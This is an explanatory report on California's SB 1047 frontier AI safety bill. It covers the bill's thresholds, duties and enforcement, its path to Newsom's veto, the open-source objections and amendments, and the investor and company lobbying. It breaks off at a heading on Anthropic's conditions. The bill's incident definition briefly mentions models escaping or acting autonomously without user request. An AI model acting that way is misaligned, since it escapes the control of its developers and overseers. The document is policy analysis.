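# California's SB 1047 campaign as a test of political receptivity to frontier AI regulation

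## What SB 1047 would have required and how a California bill becomes law

In August 2024 both houses of the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and the Legislature did not override him.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. It grew out of SB 294, a statement of intent he had filed the year before. Congress had passed no statute on the safety of advanced AI, and the main federal measure was a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden that any successor could withdraw. A California law could have set terms for much of the industry, because several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and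 Meta, had their headquarters in the state, and the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on location.

### Models, computing power and open weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the leading edge of capability. Like other modern AI models, it consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers, using large amounts of data, to improve its outputs. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its "training compute", the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Lawmakers have found this measure convenient because developers can estimate it before training begins and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But compute is a rough proxy for danger, as critics of SB 1047 emphasized.

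The bill set its computing threshold at 10^26 operations. It also defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running continuously at its maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so weeks or months is more realistic.

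Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can run or modify the model. A developer cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded or stop them from fine-tuning the model (training it further on additional data), which can add skills or remove safeguards. A law that holds developers responsible for what others later do with a model is therefore harder for open-weight developers to satisfy, and much of the early opposition came from them.

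### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the "enrolled" text of 3 September, the final copy sent to the governor after both houses agreed. The bill would have applied to "covered models". A model would have qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or if someone fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations for $90 million would therefore not have made it a covered model. Developers were to reasonably assess cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of the run.

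The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that the compute figure came from the Biden order. The cost figure was meant to keep small companies outside the bill's scope. The bill directed the state's Government Operations Agency to set the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, but gave it no power over the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. If computing kept getting cheaper, a developer could buy more operations for $100 million, and the cost condition would increasingly decide who was covered.

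Duties extended to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The wording for this last group is awkward. It covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost *above* $10 million, which on a literal reading excludes the cheap fine-tunes that are far more common. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, gave a simpler rule, under which whoever spends $10 million or more on fine-tuning is responsible for the result, and the original developer is responsible below that sum.

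All the duties aimed at one class of outcome, "critical harm". The bill counted four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a human had done it;
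- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition excluded harm that rested on information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm done by other software if the model had not materially contributed to what that software did. It also did not cover discrimination, fraud on an ordinary scale, job losses or copyright.

### What developers had to do

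The central document was the safety and security protocol, a written plan that the developer would have had to put in place before training began. The protocol had to set out protections that would meet the duty of reasonable care and a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe how the tests dealt with later modification of the model, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. The commitments had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had kept them. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state attorney general, who could ask for the full version. The developer could redact information only to protect public safety or trade secrets, or because the law already treated it as confidential.

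Developers also had to have two technical measures in place before training. The first was cybersecurity strong enough for the risks, including "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as state intelligence services. The second was the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. This limit excluded copies on other people's machines, which open-source developers had worried since the spring that the requirement would cover.

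Reasonable care, which replaced "reasonable assurance" in the August amendments, is an old negligence standard meaning the care a prudent person would take in the same position. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so writing a good protocol would not have guaranteed a company protection from a lawsuit. The comparison with other developers would also have tied each company's legal exposure to its competitors' practices. It is hard to tell whether that would have improved practices across the industry or let every company settle for the average, since no court ever applied the standard.

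Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill also flatly prohibited developers from releasing or using a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition distinguishes SB 1047 from a transparency law, which makes developers publish their plans and report incidents but adds no new duty to prevent harm.

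The bill would also have required the assessment for uses other than public release. The requirement covered any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, apart from legal compliance. A company would have had to complete the assessment before using a new model to work on its own software, even if it didn't sell the model to anyone.

From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and send a copy to the attorney general. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance each year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The bill defined this as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical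 harm and involved theft or escape of the weights, a critical failure of controls, a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, or unauthorised use to cause critical harm.

The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have barred developers from preventing employees from reporting to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. The same protection applied to warnings about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model, covered or not, even if the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks counted as employees. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who used it a monthly update.

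### Enforcement, the board and CalCompute

The attorney general would have enforced the act through civil suits. Starting in 2026, the attorney general could have sought fines from developers for safety violations, but only for those that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Injunctions had no such condition, so the attorney general could have sought one against a developer that had, for instance, written no protocol, before anyone was harmed. The act would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability on to customers in exchange for access to a model.

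SB 1047 would also have applied to operators of large computing clusters. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, ask whether it meant to train such a model, and be able to cut off its access. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules.

No state body had to approve a model before training or release. The March version of the bill went further. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes it as setting up a state entity to oversee the development of these models. The enrolled text instead created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity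 of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two members. The board would approve or reject the compute thresholds, auditing rules and guidance on preventing critical harm written by the Government Operations Agency.

The last part of the bill would have had a 14-member consortium design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing resources, and place it within the University of California if possible. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, shows that this part would have taken effect only if a budget act appropriated money for it, so Newsom's signature alone would not have created the cluster.

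### One model, step by step

Suppose Newsom had signed SB 1047 and, in early 2026, a developer is about to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million. The law would cover the model because it exceeds both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million. At the same price per operation, 10^26 operations would cost $75 million, so a model would be covered only above about 1.33 × 10^26 operations, where its training cost passes $100 million.

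Before training, SB 1047 would have required a developer to secure its systems, build the capability to shut the model down and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, publish the redacted protocol and send a copy to the attorney general. If it rented the computing power, the cluster operator would have had to collect its identity and payment details. The developer would not have needed the state's permission to start training.

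When training ends, the developer runs the tests in its protocol. If they show that the model can help a novice with some steps of making a pathogen, the developer must assess how much of this help an ordinary person could already get, whether its safeguards work, and whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. Release is unlawful if the risk is unreasonable. Otherwise, the developer may release the model, keeps its test records, and files the signed statement of compliance within 30 days. An audit and a new review of the protocol follow every year.

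Some months later, the security team discovers that an intruder has copied the weights. If the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm, the developer must report it within 72 hours. Missing that deadline is a violation, but the developer can be fined only if the violation itself caused harm or created an imminent threat. The fine is capped at $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The developer could also owe damages, which the bill did not cap.

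### From introduction to veto

California has 40 senators and 80 members of the Assembly. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* describes the route every bill takes through the two houses. The Rules Committee of the first house sends the bill to one or more policy committees according to its subject, and a bill that costs money must also pass the Appropriations Committee. Committees can amend a bill, reject it or hold it in a "suspense file" for a later hearing. A bill that passes its committees goes to the floor, where an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly. These thresholds don't depend on how many members are present, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

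The second house then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house must hold a concurrence vote to accept or refuse the changes. Once both houses have approved the same text, the bill goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or take no action.

A bill becomes law without a signature if the governor fails to return it in time, under Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution (Justia, *California Constitution*). The governor normally has 12 days, but the deadline for bills that arrive at the end of a two-year session is 30 September. Newsom acted on SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Most of the bills he signed that autumn took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the California Chamber of Commerce, a business association (CalChamber, 2024).

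Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Legislature has 60 calendar days to try, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research organisation, calls overrides "extremely rare". An override of SB 1047 was even less likely because the session ended for good on 30 November, and any further attempt would need a new bill.

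The dates and totals below come from the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
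| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurrence vote | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The enrolled bill reaches the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

Legislators amended the text ten times between 20 March and 22 August, five times in each house. The last amendment came six days before the Assembly vote, and the concurrence vote left only two days until the constitutional deadline for passing ordinary bills. From then on, Wiener could not offer Newsom further changes in exchange for his signature, so Newsom had to accept the text as it stood or reject it.

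### Four kinds of receptivity

Political receptivity is how willing voters, organised interests, legislators and the executive each are to accept a given kind of law. It is important to consider the four separately here because they disagreed about SB 1047.

Voters never cast a ballot on the bill, so evidence of their views comes from opinion polls. Most polls reported majorities in favour, but supporters and opponents disputed the wording of the questions. Companies, investors, universities, unions and advocacy groups lobbied and wrote letters on both sides. OpenAI opposed the bill, for example, while Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported it. The bill passed both houses with votes to spare, though the Assembly's 48 ayes were six short of the number needed to override a veto. The governor vetoed it, which under the state constitution kept it from becoming law unless the legislature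 overrode him.

The bill's text also changed between votes. The Senate voted 32 to 1 for the fifth amended version in May and 30 to 9 for the tenth in August. Three months of lobbying may explain some of the lost support and the amendments may explain some, but the effects cannot be separated using the vote totals alone. The same problem affects any comparison between a poll from the spring, a company's letter from July and the veto in September.

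## The objections of open-source developers and academics

Open-source developers were among the first to object to SB 1047, and Wiener rewrote several of its definitions in June 2024 to meet their concerns. Very few of them would ever have trained a covered model, but they depended on companies that might, especially Meta, whose Llama models anyone could download and modify. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and by August claimed 20 million downloads, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

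### From published weights to legal risk

A developer cannot recall weights once they are published, so a law that makes it responsible for harm done with later versions makes it answer for the actions of strangers. The developer also cannot comply if the law requires a working off switch for every copy, because it has no access to other people's machines, while a company that keeps its weights private can close a customer's account or take the model offline.

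Opponents also predicted that the bill could discourage large companies from releasing model weights. Meta gave its weights away, so even a modest legal risk might have made it stop. Start-ups and universities that could not afford to train large models would then have lost the ones they built on. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described this as the opponents' ultimate fear. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made the same prediction in a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published.

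Anyone can check the legal part of this argument against the dated versions of the bill. The forecast about Meta is harder to judge because SB 1047 was vetoed and no company had to decide whether to publish weights under it.

### Who objected, and by what means

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and entrepreneur, told Fortune (2024) in July that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but SB 1047 was not one of them. He preferred laws against specific abuses, such as deepfake pornography, along with watermarks on AI output and more money for adversarial testing. Other opponents included Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, and the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that IBM and Meta had launched in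 December 2023.

Academics were divided over the bill. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against it, and Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted Ion Stoica, director of Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, among its critics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill, as did Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

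Little of this opposition appears in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 18 June, which lists 19 organisations that opposed the bill outright. They include technology trade associations, insurers, a land title association and a trade body for traffic barricades, but no university or open-source organisation. Chapman University and student groups at Harvard and MIT appear among the supporters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. To explain why the shutdown rule worried open-source developers, the committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce.

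The developers argued their case mostly in articles, open letters and meetings with Wiener, while business associations presented it to the committee. A legislator reading the file could not easily tell how much of the concern came from the developers and how much from companies that found the argument useful.

### What the amendments changed

The version of the bill that the Senate passed, dated 16 May, gave open-source developers good reason to worry. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* compares its wording with that of the 5 June version. The May text defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Read literally, that included anyone who had downloaded the weights. Zvi supported the bill and thought its drafters had never meant this, but a lawyer advising Meta could not have relied on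 their intent.

The 5 June version limited the shutdown duty to machines held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a standard licence open to everyone, which is how developers normally publish weights. The Chamber of Commerce called the exclusion hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". On 20 June legislators replaced it with a shorter definition that covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into its own hardware, so the models people downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

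The June 20 definition still had a gap. It listed "a covered model" among the things a developer had to be able to stop, without limiting that item to models under the developer's control. The item in the enrolled text reads "a covered model controlled by a developer".

Critics were also alarmed by the range of models the bill covered. The May text applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations and to any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. Better training methods would have brought cheaper models under the second test over time. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model without hazardous capabilities, but had to certify this under penalty of perjury. The 5 June version dropped the capability test and added the $100 million floor. Zvi regretted the change but conceded that nobody could now plausibly claim the bill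 would reach academics or small businesses. Two weeks later legislators also abolished the exemption, which gave developers the same duties for every covered model.

Responsibility for modified models took longest to settle. Under the May text, the original developer was responsible for a derivative model however much work someone else had put into it. Zvi called this the biggest problem with the earlier text, because a company that published weights might have been liable for what was essentially a new model that a stranger had built from them. From 5 June, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original training compute. From 20 June, the threshold was a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations.

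The two limits are equal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For anything larger, the fixed limit is lower, so responsibility passes to the fine-tuner sooner. That helped companies like Meta and exposed firms that did very heavy fine-tuning. The law firms Orrick (2024) and Foley & Lardner (2024) described the compute limit in July, when it still had no minimum cost attached. Wiener added the $10 million floor in August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, stressed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the floor.

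| Objection | Version the Senate passed in May | 5 June | 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't shut down copies held by others | Copies held by "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator | Derivatives the developer controls; "a covered model" without that limit | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Small developers might be covered | 10^26 operations, or equivalent capability | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | Same |
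| The original developer answers for everyone's modifications | No upper limit on fine-tuning | Until fine-tuning exceeds 25% of original compute | Until fine-tuning reaches 3 × 10^25 operations | Until fine-tuning reaches 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million |

These concessions worked against the bill's purpose. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, no one could stop the copies in circulation, and the final text did not require anyone to try. Developers' duty to report safety incidents also covered only models under their control. Zvi complained that open-weight developers had received an exception in the case where a shutdown would be hardest and might matter most.

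### Fei-Fei Li's article

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, published the best-known academic attack on the bill on 6 August, after the 20 June amendments. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…*, Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, cripple open-source work with a kill switch and be a "death knell" for academic AI. She also said it ignored bias and deepfakes.

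The kill-switch argument doesn't match the bill's text when Li made it. Li wrote that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete, but the June amendments had already limited the shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controlled. The bill still allowed a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but such an order would have bound the company that broke the law and would not have applied to a copy on a student's laptop. Wiener removed the explicit mention of deletion nine days after the article appeared.

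Li's objection about liability was stronger, because the original developer did remain responsible for many versions that other people had modified. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, replied in an open letter that developers did not have to predict every use of a model, only to put reasonable safeguards in place against mass casualties and comparably severe harm. He also objected that Li had offered no other way to deal with those risks.

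She acknowledged that universities' models fell below the threshold, but warned that they would rise above it if public funding for AI research grew enough. To cross it, a university would have needed to spend more than $100 million on one training run. The more immediate worry was access to other people's models, which depended on what Meta would do. The bill's response to universities' shortage of computing power was CalCompute, which the August amendments moved to the University of California but which was still unfunded.

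After the veto, critics drew attention to Li's business interests. She had founded World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Li's article nor the members of Congress who cited it had mentioned this, and the blog Astral Codex Ten repeated the passage. The biographical note with Li's article describes her only as a computer scientist.

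Readers should have known about Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's company, World Labs. The investment is a reason to check her claims carefully, but it does not show whether they were right. World Labs was unlikely to face the bill's duties soon, since a single covered training run would have used up more than two fifths of the money it had raised. Andreessen Horowitz had a wider interest because it had invested in many AI companies. Li kept her standing after the dispute. According to a later California Senate press release, Newsom chose her to help lead the working group he convened after the veto.

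### Would a start-up using Llama 3.1 have been covered?

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model to that point, with 405 billion parameters. Meta's technical report gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This matches an estimate from a standard rule of thumb, about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), given that Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

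6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's figure for the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is 38 per cent of the 10^26 threshold. The model would therefore not have been covered by any version of the bill from 5 June onwards, whatever it cost to train. It would have been below the threshold even if the true figure were twice as high.

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of legal documents. By the same rule, this takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated that 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million, so the start-up would spend about $1,700 on computing. SB 1047's fine-tuning provision applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model, so the start-up would have no duties under the bill.

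If Llama 3.1 405B had been a covered model, the start-up would have become a developer under the bill only at 3 × 10^25 operations, about 12,000 times what it used. Reaching that limit would have required training on about 12 trillion tokens, four fifths as many as Meta had used, at a cost of $21 million. At Clark's price, anyone who reached the compute limit would already have spent more than $10 million, so the $10 million floor added in August had no effect. The floor would have begun to matter if the cost of 10^26 operations had fallen below about $33 million, or if the state had lowered the compute limit after 2027.

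Under the May text, Meta would have had to consider whether the model could perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and engineers could reasonably have disagreed about that. If it could, Meta would have had to meet the bill's duties or certify an exemption. The start-up would still have had few obligations of its own, but it had reason to wonder whether Meta would publish the next model.

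The next model was also closer to the threshold than legislators had been told. According to the committee's June analysis, the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the required compute, but Llama 3.1, released a month later, used more than a third. A successor trained with four times as much compute would have met both conditions, passing 10^26 operations and costing about $106 million at Clark's price.

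### What the amendments left unanswered

The central objection still applied to such a successor. OpenAI's documentation indicated that 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, could begin to change how one of its models behaved. According to leaked figures, the company had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the bill held the original developer responsible for any modification that used up to nearly a third of the compute needed to reach the threshold. In June the committee had questioned whether a developer could guarantee safety across that range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let regulators revise the limits from 2027.

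The $10 million floor made it harder for regulators to fix this. It protected small firms that modified a covered model by leaving the original developer responsible for what they made. At Clark's price, $10 million buys enough computing to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on almost six trillion further tokens, far more than anyone would need to remove its safeguards. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats who opposed the bill, cited the floor as a protection for open-source developers. It was correct about the people who fine-tune models, but the floor helped the company that publishes them only when someone else's modification was very expensive.

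Other August changes reduced the developer's liability without ending it. The amended bill required developers to take reasonable care and held them responsible only if their model had "materially enabled" the harm. A developer would not have been liable if an attacker could have built an equally dangerous system without the model. Calvin presented this as the ordinary rule in negligence law, which would have applied to Meta whether or not Newsom signed the bill.

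The remaining disagreement was over who should carry the risk. The Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm. Supporters answered that this would do little against the harms the bill addressed because, as Astral Codex Ten put it, a terrorist group that fine-tunes a model will not comply with California regulations. If anyone can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, the only reasonable precaution for a sufficiently dangerous model may be to keep its weights private. Supporters could accept that result, but many open-source developers saw it as a ban on publishing the most capable models. No amendment to the definitions could have reconciled the two views.

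By contrast, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of Creative Commons, which writes free licences for sharing creative work, argued that SB 1047 would make open-source models safer and more popular with developers. A firm choosing a model to build on has to consider the risk that its product will cause serious harm and leave it liable. If the original developer has tested the model and installed safeguards, that risk is lower and the model is more attractive.

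Lessig's argument concerns demand for open models, while the critics worried about supply. Both could have been right. Start-ups might have preferred a tested Llama, but Meta might have decided not to release one because it would have had to pay for testing a model it gave away. Lessig's argument is strongest if publishers benefit from wide use of their models and if testing costs little compared with training. Meta had declared a strong commitment to open models, but nobody outside the company could know how much legal risk it would accept to keep releasing them.

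### What the reaction measured

No open-weight model available in summer 2024 is known to have met the final definition of a covered model. Among companies that published weights, Meta was the most likely to release one soon. Everyone else had an indirect interest in what Meta decided. Judging by the 20 million downloads, this group appears to have been large, though one person can download a model many times, and many who download it never build anything with it.

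Nobody knows how many open-source developers believed the bill would regulate them directly, because the campaign produced articles and letters from prominent people, which can't be converted into a share of all developers. Li's article suggests that mistaken beliefs about the shutdown rule persisted well after the text had changed, even among experts. But misinformation doesn't explain the whole reaction. The May wording supported the developers' fears about both shutdown and derivatives, and people who had read that version had no particular reason to study the next five.

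Some opponents acknowledged the amendments, but there is little sign that the changes won their support. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition said the amendments took "important steps" on open source but continued to oppose the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, maintained the firm's opposition. Li published her article four days later. In September, Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many critics still expected the bill to damage open models. It also included Wiener's reply that he had written the open-source community's concerns into the text.

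Some of these opponents probably objected to any liability for model developers and would have rejected every version. Others may have been willing to accept a narrower duty but distrusted a bill that had started so broad, or still feared that Meta would withdraw. Their public statements don't show which opponents belonged to which group, because few of them specified in advance what amendment would end their opposition. Anthropic did so in July, when it signalled that it could support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. But Anthropic did not publish the weights of its models, so its response is weak evidence about the open-source community.

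## How AI companies and investors fought or bargained over the bill

Most of the companies and investors that took a public position on SB 1047 opposed it. Bloomberg Law reported that trade groups for the largest technology firms had been against the bill since Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Start-ups and their investors became much more vocal after the Senate vote in May. Anthropic instead sent the legislature a list of changes and promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all of them. On 15 August Wiener agreed to about half, which removed several clauses that other opponents had attacked hardest. Each company's response is some evidence of whether it objected to those clauses or to any binding state law on frontier models.

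### The investors' campaign

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) fought the bill publicly, launching a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the site claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". The firm's main legal complaint was that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models (Midha, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, June 2024).

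Y Combinator, which funds and coaches very young start-ups, organised a letter the same month. Roughly 140 AI start-ups signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. They wanted people who abuse AI tools to be held responsible, arguing that developers often cannot predict how others will use a model. They also objected to the perjury penalty for false certificates, and claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

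Wiener (2024) replied to both organisations on 1 July that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest prediction that turned out wrong would not be a crime. He was right, and Y Combinator's claim was false as written. A month later a16z (2024) made a better version of the argument. The firm accepted that perjury had to be wilful but pointed out that executives would have to swear to such things as how severe the harms from a model might be and how likely the company's own precautions were to fail. Nobody can state such things precisely, so lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable danger, and the state would learn very little from the certificates.

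Wiener's letter was also wrong about when the attorney general could sue. He wrote that a suit was possible only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but the bill at that point allowed large penalties before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic made this its main complaint three weeks later.

Much of a16z's reply concerned start-ups, and its arguments varied in quality. The firm called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because several companies in its portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training. But the bill counted the cost of training a single model, and a start-up has to spread its money over experiments, data and several generations of models. The firm also listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B as models already above 3 × 10^25 operations. That limit applied only to fine-tuning, and Wiener had said that no publicly released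 model had reached the higher limit for training from scratch.

The firm had a stronger argument about growth. It cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate training runs would grow from 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about 20 months. It compared the bill's compute threshold to 1990s export controls, which defined a supercomputer by a speed that today's phones exceed. The comparison would be apt if SB 1047 had used only a compute threshold, but the bill also had a $100 million cost condition, which would have kept some start-ups exempt as computing became cheaper.

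The firm had read the bill more carefully than Wiener on the missing minimum cost for fine-tuning and the gap in the June shutdown rule, both of which legislators later corrected.

Garrison Lovely accused a16z of lying. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely pointed out that the firm had told the public that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for hazardous purposes. The bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In its letter of 2 August, a16z quoted that definition and complained that it was vague, which is a different and more defensible objection.

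The National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund, wrote its own letter in August. NVCA (2024) called the bill's standards ambiguous and impractical and warned of criminal liability. It also argued that losing even a few AI start-ups could reduce revenue for a state that had a budget deficit and depended heavily on capital gains tax.

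Wiener had asked Y Combinator for its views in 2023, before he introduced the bill, and on 1 July 2024 he was still waiting for detailed proposals from both Y Combinator and a16z. The 14-page reply from a16z urged him to reconsider the perjury clause but offered no replacement wording for any part of the bill. By then Wiener was comparing the dispute to the gang rivalry in *West Side Story*, and he told Fortune that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

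### The large companies and their associations

Meta said it opposed SB 1047 because of the bill's effect on innovation in California, especially on open-source models. Kevin McKinley, the company's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board in early August that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals. But he called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). He may have meant that the bill had faults throughout, or that Meta saw little to gain from proposing changes. The company declined to discuss the August amendments.

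Google also opposed the bill. Microsoft was much less prominent in the public argument than Meta or OpenAI. Trade associations did much of the industry's lobbying in Sacramento, including TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a separate national body, asked Newsom for a veto in a letter that cited Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat who opposed the bill. An association's letter is weak evidence of any one member's position, since members may disagree with it.

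Lobbying reports do not show how much a company spent on SB 1047. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their total payments each quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but not to divide the total among those bills. State legislators considered roughly 50 bills related to AI that session, and a company like Google also lobbies on privacy, tax and employment law. Its total for 2024 would be an upper limit on its reported spending against SB 1047, and probably far above the actual amount.

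OpenAI did not come out against the bill until 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, when Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a letter. OpenAI's staff had been talking with Wiener's for several months. The company also emailed the letter to the press, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) praised the aim of safe frontier models but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. Kwon did not ask for changes to any clause or mention the previous week's amendments.

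Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was almost right, because although Kwon named the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the Board of Frontier Models, he objected to a state running them and did not criticise how the clauses worked.

### Anthropic's conditions

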